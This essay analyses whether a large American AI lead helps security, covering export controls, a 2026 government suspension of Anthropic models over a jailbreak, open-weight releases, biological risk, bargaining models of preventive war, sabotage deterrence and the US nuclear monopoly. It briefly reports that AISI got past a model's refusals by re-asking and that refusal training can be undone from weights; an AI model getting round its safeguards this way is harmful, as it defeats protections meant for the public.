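A country that dominates the supply of chips and models can refuse them to people it does not trust, or supply them on conditions. Pilz and colleagues note that a small number of cloud companies probably own much of the world's AI computing power. These companies could check who their customers are and shut down models causing harm. Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler, for reasons unrelated to AI, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. American export controls against China apply the same idea to a whole country, and the nuclear nonproliferation regime has long attached conditions to the supply of nuclear technology.

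On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

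Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Since the government published no detailed evidence with its order, outsiders could not tell how serious the jailbreak was.

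In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Both models were back the next day, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let the government test its frontier models before release and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

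A government can therefore withdraw a closed model within hours and use that power to get promises from its developer. But the order could not separate attackers from defenders by nationality. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' nationality, so American customers lost access along with foreign ones. Even if it could have checked, the order would have excluded foreign defenders. The order also left competing models on sale, so if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, attackers lost very little.

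Control over chips works better against a country than against a small group. A country needs enormous computing power to train frontier models or run millions of copies. Running a single model that someone else has trained takes much less, and export controls cannot make computing power scarce enough to stop a criminal from doing it. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

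### What ends a head start

Publishing a model's weights ends a head start over almost everyone at once. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI got past the refusals without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

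Leading does not let the United States control whether dangerous capabilities spread, because the follower decides whether to publish its own models. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping more of their best models private. Yet in July, Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. Keeping a dangerous Chinese model private would do more to stop criminals from getting it than extending the American lead by several months.

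Theft can end a head start even sooner, though not necessarily over every rival. A state that steals a model may keep it secret and use it only for its own spying, which gives one more government the capability but doesn't give it to terrorists. If the thieves publish the model, the result is the same as an open-weight release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws that require strong protection for model weights, regular test attacks on companies' security, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers.

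Even if nobody publishes or steals the model, the access effect gradually lets others train their own. Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train. The table shows what the same capability would cost later if training costs fell threefold or sixfold each year. The threefold rate is slightly slower than the older rates for image recognition, and the sixfold rate is an illustration of faster progress:

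| Time since first training | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 year | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 years | $111 million | $28 million |
| 4 years | $12 million | $0.8 million |

A large company could afford the model after two years at either rate. A group with $10 million would have to wait a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. It would also need skilled engineers and suitable data, so the real delay could be longer.

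A small group can get a dangerous capability much sooner from an open-weight model than by waiting for costs to fall. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones in cyber tasks. If every developer agreed to stop publishing models with a certain dangerous capability, and kept them secure, the head start over small groups could grow from months to years, even if the American lead over China did not grow. But such an agreement would need China's consent, perhaps in return for a share of the benefits, and it would do little to hold back a government that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

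### When is a delay enough?

A delay can be enough to deal with software flaws because fixes last. Once Mozilla fixes a bug and a user installs the new version, that bug no longer puts the user at risk, even if an attacker has a model that could have found it. Defenders can also check new code before they release it, and Mozilla plans to do this automatically. Four months, the low end of the estimated range, would be enough time for about eight patches in a row at an average of two weeks each, and large companies can work on many at once.

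Four months is not enough time for every organisation, though. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools. The organisations most at risk are those that depend on volunteers to write patches or are slow to install them. Basic precautions such as two-factor authentication may help them more than a slightly longer head start, because these precautions work against many attacks whether or not anyone has found the flaw.

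Biological weapons are harder to defend against with the same delay, because the human body can't be patched like software. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. Any new drug then has to pass tests for safety and effectiveness, which Amodei says typically takes seven or eight years in the United States and Europe. He thinks AI and changes to the rules could shorten this, and regulators can move faster in an emergency, but a six-month lead would still be far too short to develop and test most treatments.

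Some of the relevant capability already exists. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. These tests do not measure whether someone could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI's figure of four to seven months applies only to cyber capabilities, so the delay for biology could be longer or shorter.

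A short lead could still help against biological weapons if governments used it to control the materials needed to make them. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and governments can restrict certain laboratory equipment. Pilz and colleagues argue that such measures could work even after the knowledge has spread. Unlike a search for cures, they do not require the defender to have a better model than the attacker. Governments could also start on them without a lead, before any model becomes dangerous.

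A delay is least useful against AI that nobody can control. The leader cannot safely use such a system to defend against another one, and withholding it does not stop others from building their own as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could pause together, but think this would work only while few others had the capability. A longer pause would require worldwide coordination and close supervision of computing power, and they doubt that even this could fully stop the spread.

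## Does a large lead make war less or more likely?

A large lead probably makes war less likely once it exists, because a rival that is hopelessly behind gains nothing by fighting. The risk is greater while the leader is pulling away. A rival that expects to be much weaker soon has a reason to attack now, and the leader cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit its later strength. Nuclear weapons would probably still protect the rival, which would weaken both effects.

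### How a clear lead could keep the peace

A country with a large lead has better weapons with which to threaten an attacker, and less reason to rush its own AI projects. A clear lead could also prevent wars that start because each side overestimates its chances. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why countries sometimes fail to reach one.

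One of Fearon's explanations for war is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Suppose that "almost certain" meant 90%, and that each side expected war losses worth a tenth of what was at stake. Russia would then have wanted at least 80% of what was at stake to stay at peace, and Japan at least 40%, so no settlement could have satisfied both.

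A visible lead would bring such estimates closer together, but leads in AI are hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count planes or missiles. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. American companies add to the uncertainty by keeping some of their best models private for months.

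Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, considers this uncertainty the main danger. She expects the greatest risk in the years before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for such mistakes. Afterwards, governments could use the technology to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

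Kreps argues for fast and open development, which is different from a large lead. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and how much computing power they use, but admits that a country that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A leader that keeps its models secret to protect its lead would prolong the uncertainty that worries her. Fearon's new essay for the same collection also gives a reason to doubt the forecasts. Each war is a one-off event with no real test data, so a government could hardly tell whether its AI's predictions were any good.

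A follower may have its own reason not to attack the leader. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy what China hoped to copy. This is plausible, because Chinese companies currently learn a great deal from American models. But if the United States stops the copying, China will have less to lose from an attack.

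### Why a rival might attack while it still can

The opposite argument comes from bargaining theory, which treats war as a costly way of dividing something that both sides want. Suppose that a rival could secure a share *p* of the prize by fighting now, at a cost *c*, and expects to get a share *q* if it waits until the leader has pulled ahead. The rival does better by fighting if

*p* − *c* > *q*

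If *p* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2, fighting is worth 0.2, so a rival attacks if it expects a later share of 0.1 but not if it expects 0.25. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a slightly different condition, *p*(1 − *d*) > *q*, where *p* is the chance of winning everything and *d* is the fraction of the prize that the war destroys. With *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, fighting is again worth 0.2.

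A growing lead changes more than one of these numbers, as some invented values show:

| Situation | *p* | *c* | Value of attacking | *q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is slightly ahead and will stay so | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Peace |
| The leader is about to pull far ahead | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Attack |
| The leader is about to pull moderately ahead | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Peace |
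| The same, but the rival can attack cheaply | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Attack |
| The leader is already far ahead | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.1 | Peace |

A large lead could keep the peace once a country has it, but a rival can attack while the country is still pulling ahead. People who think a large lead prevents war usually have the first stage in mind, and their critics are thinking of the second, so both can be right.

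What a rival would lose by attacking matters as much as the size of the lead. An invader would lose a lot, whereas a state that launches a cyberattack on a data centre may lose very little, especially if the victim cannot prove who did it. A moderate lead that would never provoke an invasion could therefore still provoke sabotage.

A large advantage from striking first creates a separate danger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can each shoot the other in the back. No peaceful settlement is safe if striking first rather than defending raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a country wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 35% when it defends, the difference is 0.3. With costs of 0.1 for each side, any settlement leaves at least one of them tempted to attack. With costs of 0.2 each, some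 settlements are safe.

AI could create such an advantage if it made surprise cyberattacks more effective. But in his new essay Fearon also expects cyberattacks to make generals less confident in any complicated operation, since they could never be sure their own systems were sound. If both sides had this worry, it might discourage them from starting a war.

Powell also gives a reason to doubt that reducing uncertainty always reduces danger. In the 1930s, Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted and tried to satisfy him with one concession after another. It became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would be enough. Similarly, China might tolerate an American lead while American intentions were unclear, but turn to force once it was convinced that the United States meant to dominate it.

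### Why the leader cannot simply promise a larger share

When *p* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, a promise to give the rival 0.25 later would prevent the war. The leader would gladly make that promise, since war would harm it too. But once it is far ahead, it could give the rival just 0.1, and no world court or police force could make it give more. The rival knows this when it decides whether to attack. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both countries would prefer such a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless.

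The leader could try to compensate the rival in advance for its smaller share later. Suppose the prize is worth one unit a year for ten years, and a war now would leave the rival with 0.2 a year, or two units in all. If the leader becomes dominant after the first year and then gives the rival only 0.1 a year, the rival gets 0.9 over the remaining nine years. The leader would have to hand over 1.1 units in the first year to make up the difference, but only one unit is available that year, so war follows even if the leader offers all of it.

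The leader can avoid war if it pulls ahead more slowly. For example, if the rival could still secure 0.15 a year by fighting in the second year, and 0.1 a year only from the third, the leader could keep the peace by giving it 0.65 in the first year, 0.55 in the second and 0.1 a year after that. The rival ends up just as weak, but it never has to trust the leader to give more than the leader will later want to. Powell therefore expects war when a shift in power is both large and rapid, and an intelligence explosion would shift power about as rapidly as possible.

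*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be difficult if a rival is very confident that the United States will both gain the advantage and abuse it. If the rival is unsure, a more modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. One intended benefit of a clear lead, certainty about who will win, would therefore make reassurance harder.

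### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the threat of an attack could keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They think the major powers may soon be in a position they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In this position, no country tries to gain dominance through superintelligence because each expects its rivals would sabotage the project.

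The threatened sabotage could begin with hacking and secret tampering with a rival's models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) puts the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains at the extreme end. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such a balance should slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. The balance would also limit how useful a lead could be, because any attempt by the leading country to make its lead decisive would bring on an attack.

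Deterrence of this kind fails if the rival does not notice the project in time. Suppose success is worth 10 to the leader and failure is worth −5. If the rival detects 80% of attempts and its sabotage works 80% of the time, it stops 64% of them. An attempt is then worth 0.4 on average (36% of 10, minus 64% of 5), so the leader tries. If both rates rise to 90%, the rival stops 81% of attempts. The average value of an attempt falls to −2.15, and the leader holds back. But if the rival detects only half of all attempts, even perfect sabotage would not deter the leader.

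Detection is hard because the important progress happens in software. A rival can see a large data centre, but Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House collection that outside signs alone probably cannot show whether the centre's computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes.

Each side also has to know what would provoke an attack. There is no obvious line between ordinary research and a bid for superintelligence, because a company can use the same chips and many of the same methods for both. Amodei says AI systems are already helping to build their successors at American companies. If China treated that as the line, it would have to decide whether the United States had crossed it in 2026. Brundage distinguishes the threat of force against a country that breaks agreed safety standards from a strike by a frightened rival, which is more likely when no such standards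 exist.

Sabotage could also escalate. Mueller expects attacks below some level to be too subtle or limited to risk a nuclear response, and retaliation is difficult if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. This makes small attacks tempting. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme even now.

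Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries already have the means and motive to threaten each other's AI projects, and that analysing this is no more a call to war than analysing nuclear deterrence was. They think AI projects are vulnerable enough for deterrence to work, and that governments can prevent escalation and discourage dangerous projects if they maintain the balance carefully.

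The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly convincing. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but a government trying to deter a superintelligence project has to judge how far secret research has progressed and act before it is too late. This form of deterrence also requires each side to leave its projects vulnerable, so a leader that improves its security to prevent theft would unintentionally weaken deterrence.

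### Is racing for a large lead self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman describe the same conflict between security and stability as a dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Very strict security may also require the United States to concentrate its work in a few places, which makes the work easier to destroy in a single strike. They think a rival might choose a limited attack, hoping that neither side would let it grow into a nuclear war.

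They also argue that a sudden lead is the hardest kind to use safely. AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage only if it improves too quickly for others to respond, but that speed also leaves the owner little time to learn how to control the AI.

They conclude from these dangers that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r* can expect 10*r* from holding back and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing. Holding back is better if *r* is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so a modest amount of trust would be enough.

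The conclusion depends on the payoff for racing alone. If a country valued sole possession of superintelligence at 12 instead of 2, it would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman consider the lower payoff more realistic because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks the United States could avoid all three would see much less reason to hold back.

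Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted such a risk during the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might do so if the other were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

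They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They published this in October 2026, a month before the United States tightened its rules on rented computing power. If they are right about China, loud American talk of a race could lead China to start racing.

### Power inside the leading country

Whoever controlled a decisive AI system would be stronger than the rest of their own country as well as its rivals. They might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A human soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system might obey whoever controlled it unless its developers had built in a higher principle. A government in a race would also tend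 to develop the system quickly and secretly, with little public oversight. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner fears a foreign dictatorship built on superintelligence, while an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

This weakens the main moral argument for an American lead, that democracies would use the power better. It also makes a rival's fears more reasonable, because even if China trusted the present American government, it could not know who would control the system a few years later.

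For now, close competition between American companies gives some protection against one group controlling the most powerful AI. If the government merged the companies into one national project, it could be easier to use the country's lead to work on safety, but the most powerful AI would be under a single chain of command. A wide national lead is less dangerous in this respect if several developers are competing.

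### Could a lead overcome nuclear weapons?

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that a large enough lead would be decisive. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the leader would have to be able to defeat its nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible to find and disable them. Fearon disagrees. His essay for the Perry World House collection is the most detailed technical assessment of the question here, though he is a political scientist, not a weapons engineer. He argues that the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every weapon or an almost perfect defence against those that survived.

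A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, missile launchers on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, all at about the same time. AI could help with the search, but the attack would still depend on thousands of pieces of equipment working as planned, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is, if each attack succeeds or fails independently:

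| Weapons to destroy | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 18% |

In practice the failures would not be independent. A method that missed one submarine might miss them all.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, even without equally good AI. For example, it can build decoys. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, emphasizes decoys and argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could each put missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of enemy ships. They could protect the systems that give launch orders by disconnecting them from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack that still got through might disable the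 weapons only temporarily, in which case the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, and cheap decoys can multiply the number of targets. If a defence did stop every missile, a country could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Smugglers could also hide small nuclear devices in the leading country before a war. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

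North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it because it has a modest nuclear force. Fearon thinks the same would be true of a nuclear power facing a country with much better AI. In a conflict over something vital, the weaker country could always raise the risk of nuclear war, so the result would depend more on how much each side cared than on whose technology was better.

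In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons prevent *q* from falling very far. A China that could still destroy American cities would not expect a share of only 0.1 on questions of survival, however far behind it was in AI, so it would have little reason to fight a preventive war.

A lead of months looks especially inadequate, because a new idea for tracking submarines would still require factories, sensors, trained crews and military plans, and Fearon expects delays at every stage. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that superintelligence would compress decades of progress into a few years. If it sped up manufacturing and military preparation as much as research, a two-year lead could leave the defender too little time to adapt. Fearon himself says that time lags could matter in conventional war.

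Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting the limits of superintelligence. They compare people who try to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but a country would need much more than the possibility that its AI could do something nobody had thought of to justify risking its own cities.

Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe, so a Chinese leader who wrongly feared an American first strike might still attack, or take precautions that make an accidental war more likely. Fearon mentions missiles that receive their targets before launch and need no further contact, and he calls them dangerous. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country losing ground might let AI decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation.

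AI could still change the outcome of wars over less vital territory, where neither side would resort to nuclear weapons. If China got much better targeting first, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American lead could help protect those forces. Fearon guesses that once both sides had the technology, it would favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground.

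### When each argument holds

A large lead is most likely to keep the peace if the rival can see it, if it grows slowly enough for both sides to adjust, and if the rival remains confident in its nuclear forces. It helps if the rival gains something from the leader's progress. The risk of a preventive attack is greatest if the rival expects a sudden and permanent loss of power, can still do something to stop it, and does not believe the leader's promises.

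The present situation is closer to the first case than the second. An American lead of six or seven months does not threaten China's submarines or missiles, and China still benefits from American models. Even a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is Anthropic's target, would not necessarily change this as long as new discoveries take years to become weapons. The same lead would be much more provocative during an intelligence explosion, particularly if the United States had by then cut China off from its chips and models.

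American officials can also increase the danger through what they say, even if the technology doesn't change. Trump and Bessent have both talked as if the winner of the race would take everything. A Chinese leader who believed them would expect a very small share after an American victory, despite Fearon's argument about submarines.

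## What did the United States gain from its nuclear monopoly?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. The monopoly did not lead the Soviet Union to accept any limits on its own programme, and it ended years earlier than American intelligence expected. Lasting limits came later, when both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from building their own. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent for what an American AI lead could achieve, but the countries that gave up the bomb were mostly weaker ones and did not include the Soviet Union, the main rival.

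### The American offer of 1946

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee's advisers. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March.

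The advisers rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes them as seeing "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in such a system. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, they thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

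Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the American proposal to the United Nations, made it tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe both:

| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
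| American bombs | The US gives them up in the last stage | The US destroys them within three months |
| Punishment for violations | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the American proposal to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

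Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have found targets for an American attack, and letting foreigners travel freely might have weakened Stalin's hold on the country. The United States and its allies also had a majority at the United Nations, so any international authority would probably have been under American influence. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

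Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Soviet documents to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

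The monopoly also made the Americans less willing to compromise. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. The Americans would have had more reason to make concessions if they had expected their monopoly to last only four years, as it did.

The bomb also gave Washington little leverage over other questions. Byrnes had hoped it would help him in negotiations about postwar Europe, and turned to international control after finding that it did not. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly. The strongest argument for a real gain is that the bomb deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which American ground forces were too small to stop. That is possible but hard to prove, since CIA analysts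 thought at the time that Soviet leaders did not intend to attack.

### Why the United States did not attack first

Some people wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. So did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to someone who heard him speak. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. In this case, the leader had the motive for a preventive attack because it expected its advantage to disappear.

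The United States could not have carried out such a threat. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. The country had about seven bombs at the end of that year, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, kept the numbers so secret that the officers writing the plans did not know them. They also did not know where many of the important targets were.

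Even a successful strike on the nuclear plants would probably have started a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Soviet forces would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and that millions of people would have died. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home.

Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace. Officials who believed the monopoly would last into the 1950s saw no need to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an attack would have been a more realistic option if the government had known how fast the Soviet programme was advancing and where its facilities were. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

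### How long the monopoly was supposed to last

American estimates of the first Soviet bomb varied widely, and the later ones were not better. The early figures in the table come from Zaidi and Dafoe, and the intelligence estimates from Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*:

| Date of estimate | Who made it | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led wartime science policy | Other countries could catch up within four years |
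| From November 1945 | Groves | Usually in 20 years |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | The CIA | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | The CIA | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The CIA | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. The analysts had little evidence to work with. In the 1948 estimate, published by the Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they wrote that it was impossible to determine the project's exact status, but still called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date for a first bomb.

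Their main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known supply, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that they controlled 97% of the world's output. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, but it was already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains and learning to use ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium.

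The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury says that nobody needed so much for anything else. By the CIA's own calculations, the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted the old surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union did not have that much uranium, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

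Secrecy made such errors harder to correct. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could find enough uranium to build a bomb fairly soon, but security rules limited what they could say and to whom. Groves had more secret information than his critics, so he could dismiss them as uninformed.

Anyone who judges China's progress in AI from its supply of chips could make a similar mistake. The risk is smaller, though, because Americans can test the models that Chinese companies release, while the CIA could not check its estimate until the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

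### What the Soviet Union learned from the Americans

Soviet spies had been inside the bomb project during the war. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the United States with the British team. The first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Lyncean Group, a discussion group on science and technology.

The US government also gave away useful information. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's enormous cost and partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves later removed a passage about an unexpected problem with the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but Soviet readers noticed the change when they compared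 the two editions.

The Soviet Union also gained the certainty that an atomic bomb would work, which no security system could have kept secret. Steury calls this advantage "incalculable". Arbel and Tokson think DeepSeek got the same advantage from OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Even with the knowledge to build a bomb, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. One historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. The industrial work is much of the reason the American monopoly lasted four years rather than one. This supports the view that a lead in factories and materials is easier to keep than a lead in ideas.

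According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI project would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's team designed the bomb. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. This is a problem for Greenblatt's proposal to save most of a lead for a late pause, since much of that lead might be gone by then.

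### When restraint came

The end of the monopoly started a much larger arms race. The superpowers' combined stockpile grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the American lead did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even among allies.

In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal than Baruch's. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up the bomb or accept international ownership of its mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. It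 promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The main agreement came in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated together with other countries. It has three parts:

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accept IAEA inspections.
- The five countries that had already tested them promise not to help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
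- All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology agree to share it.

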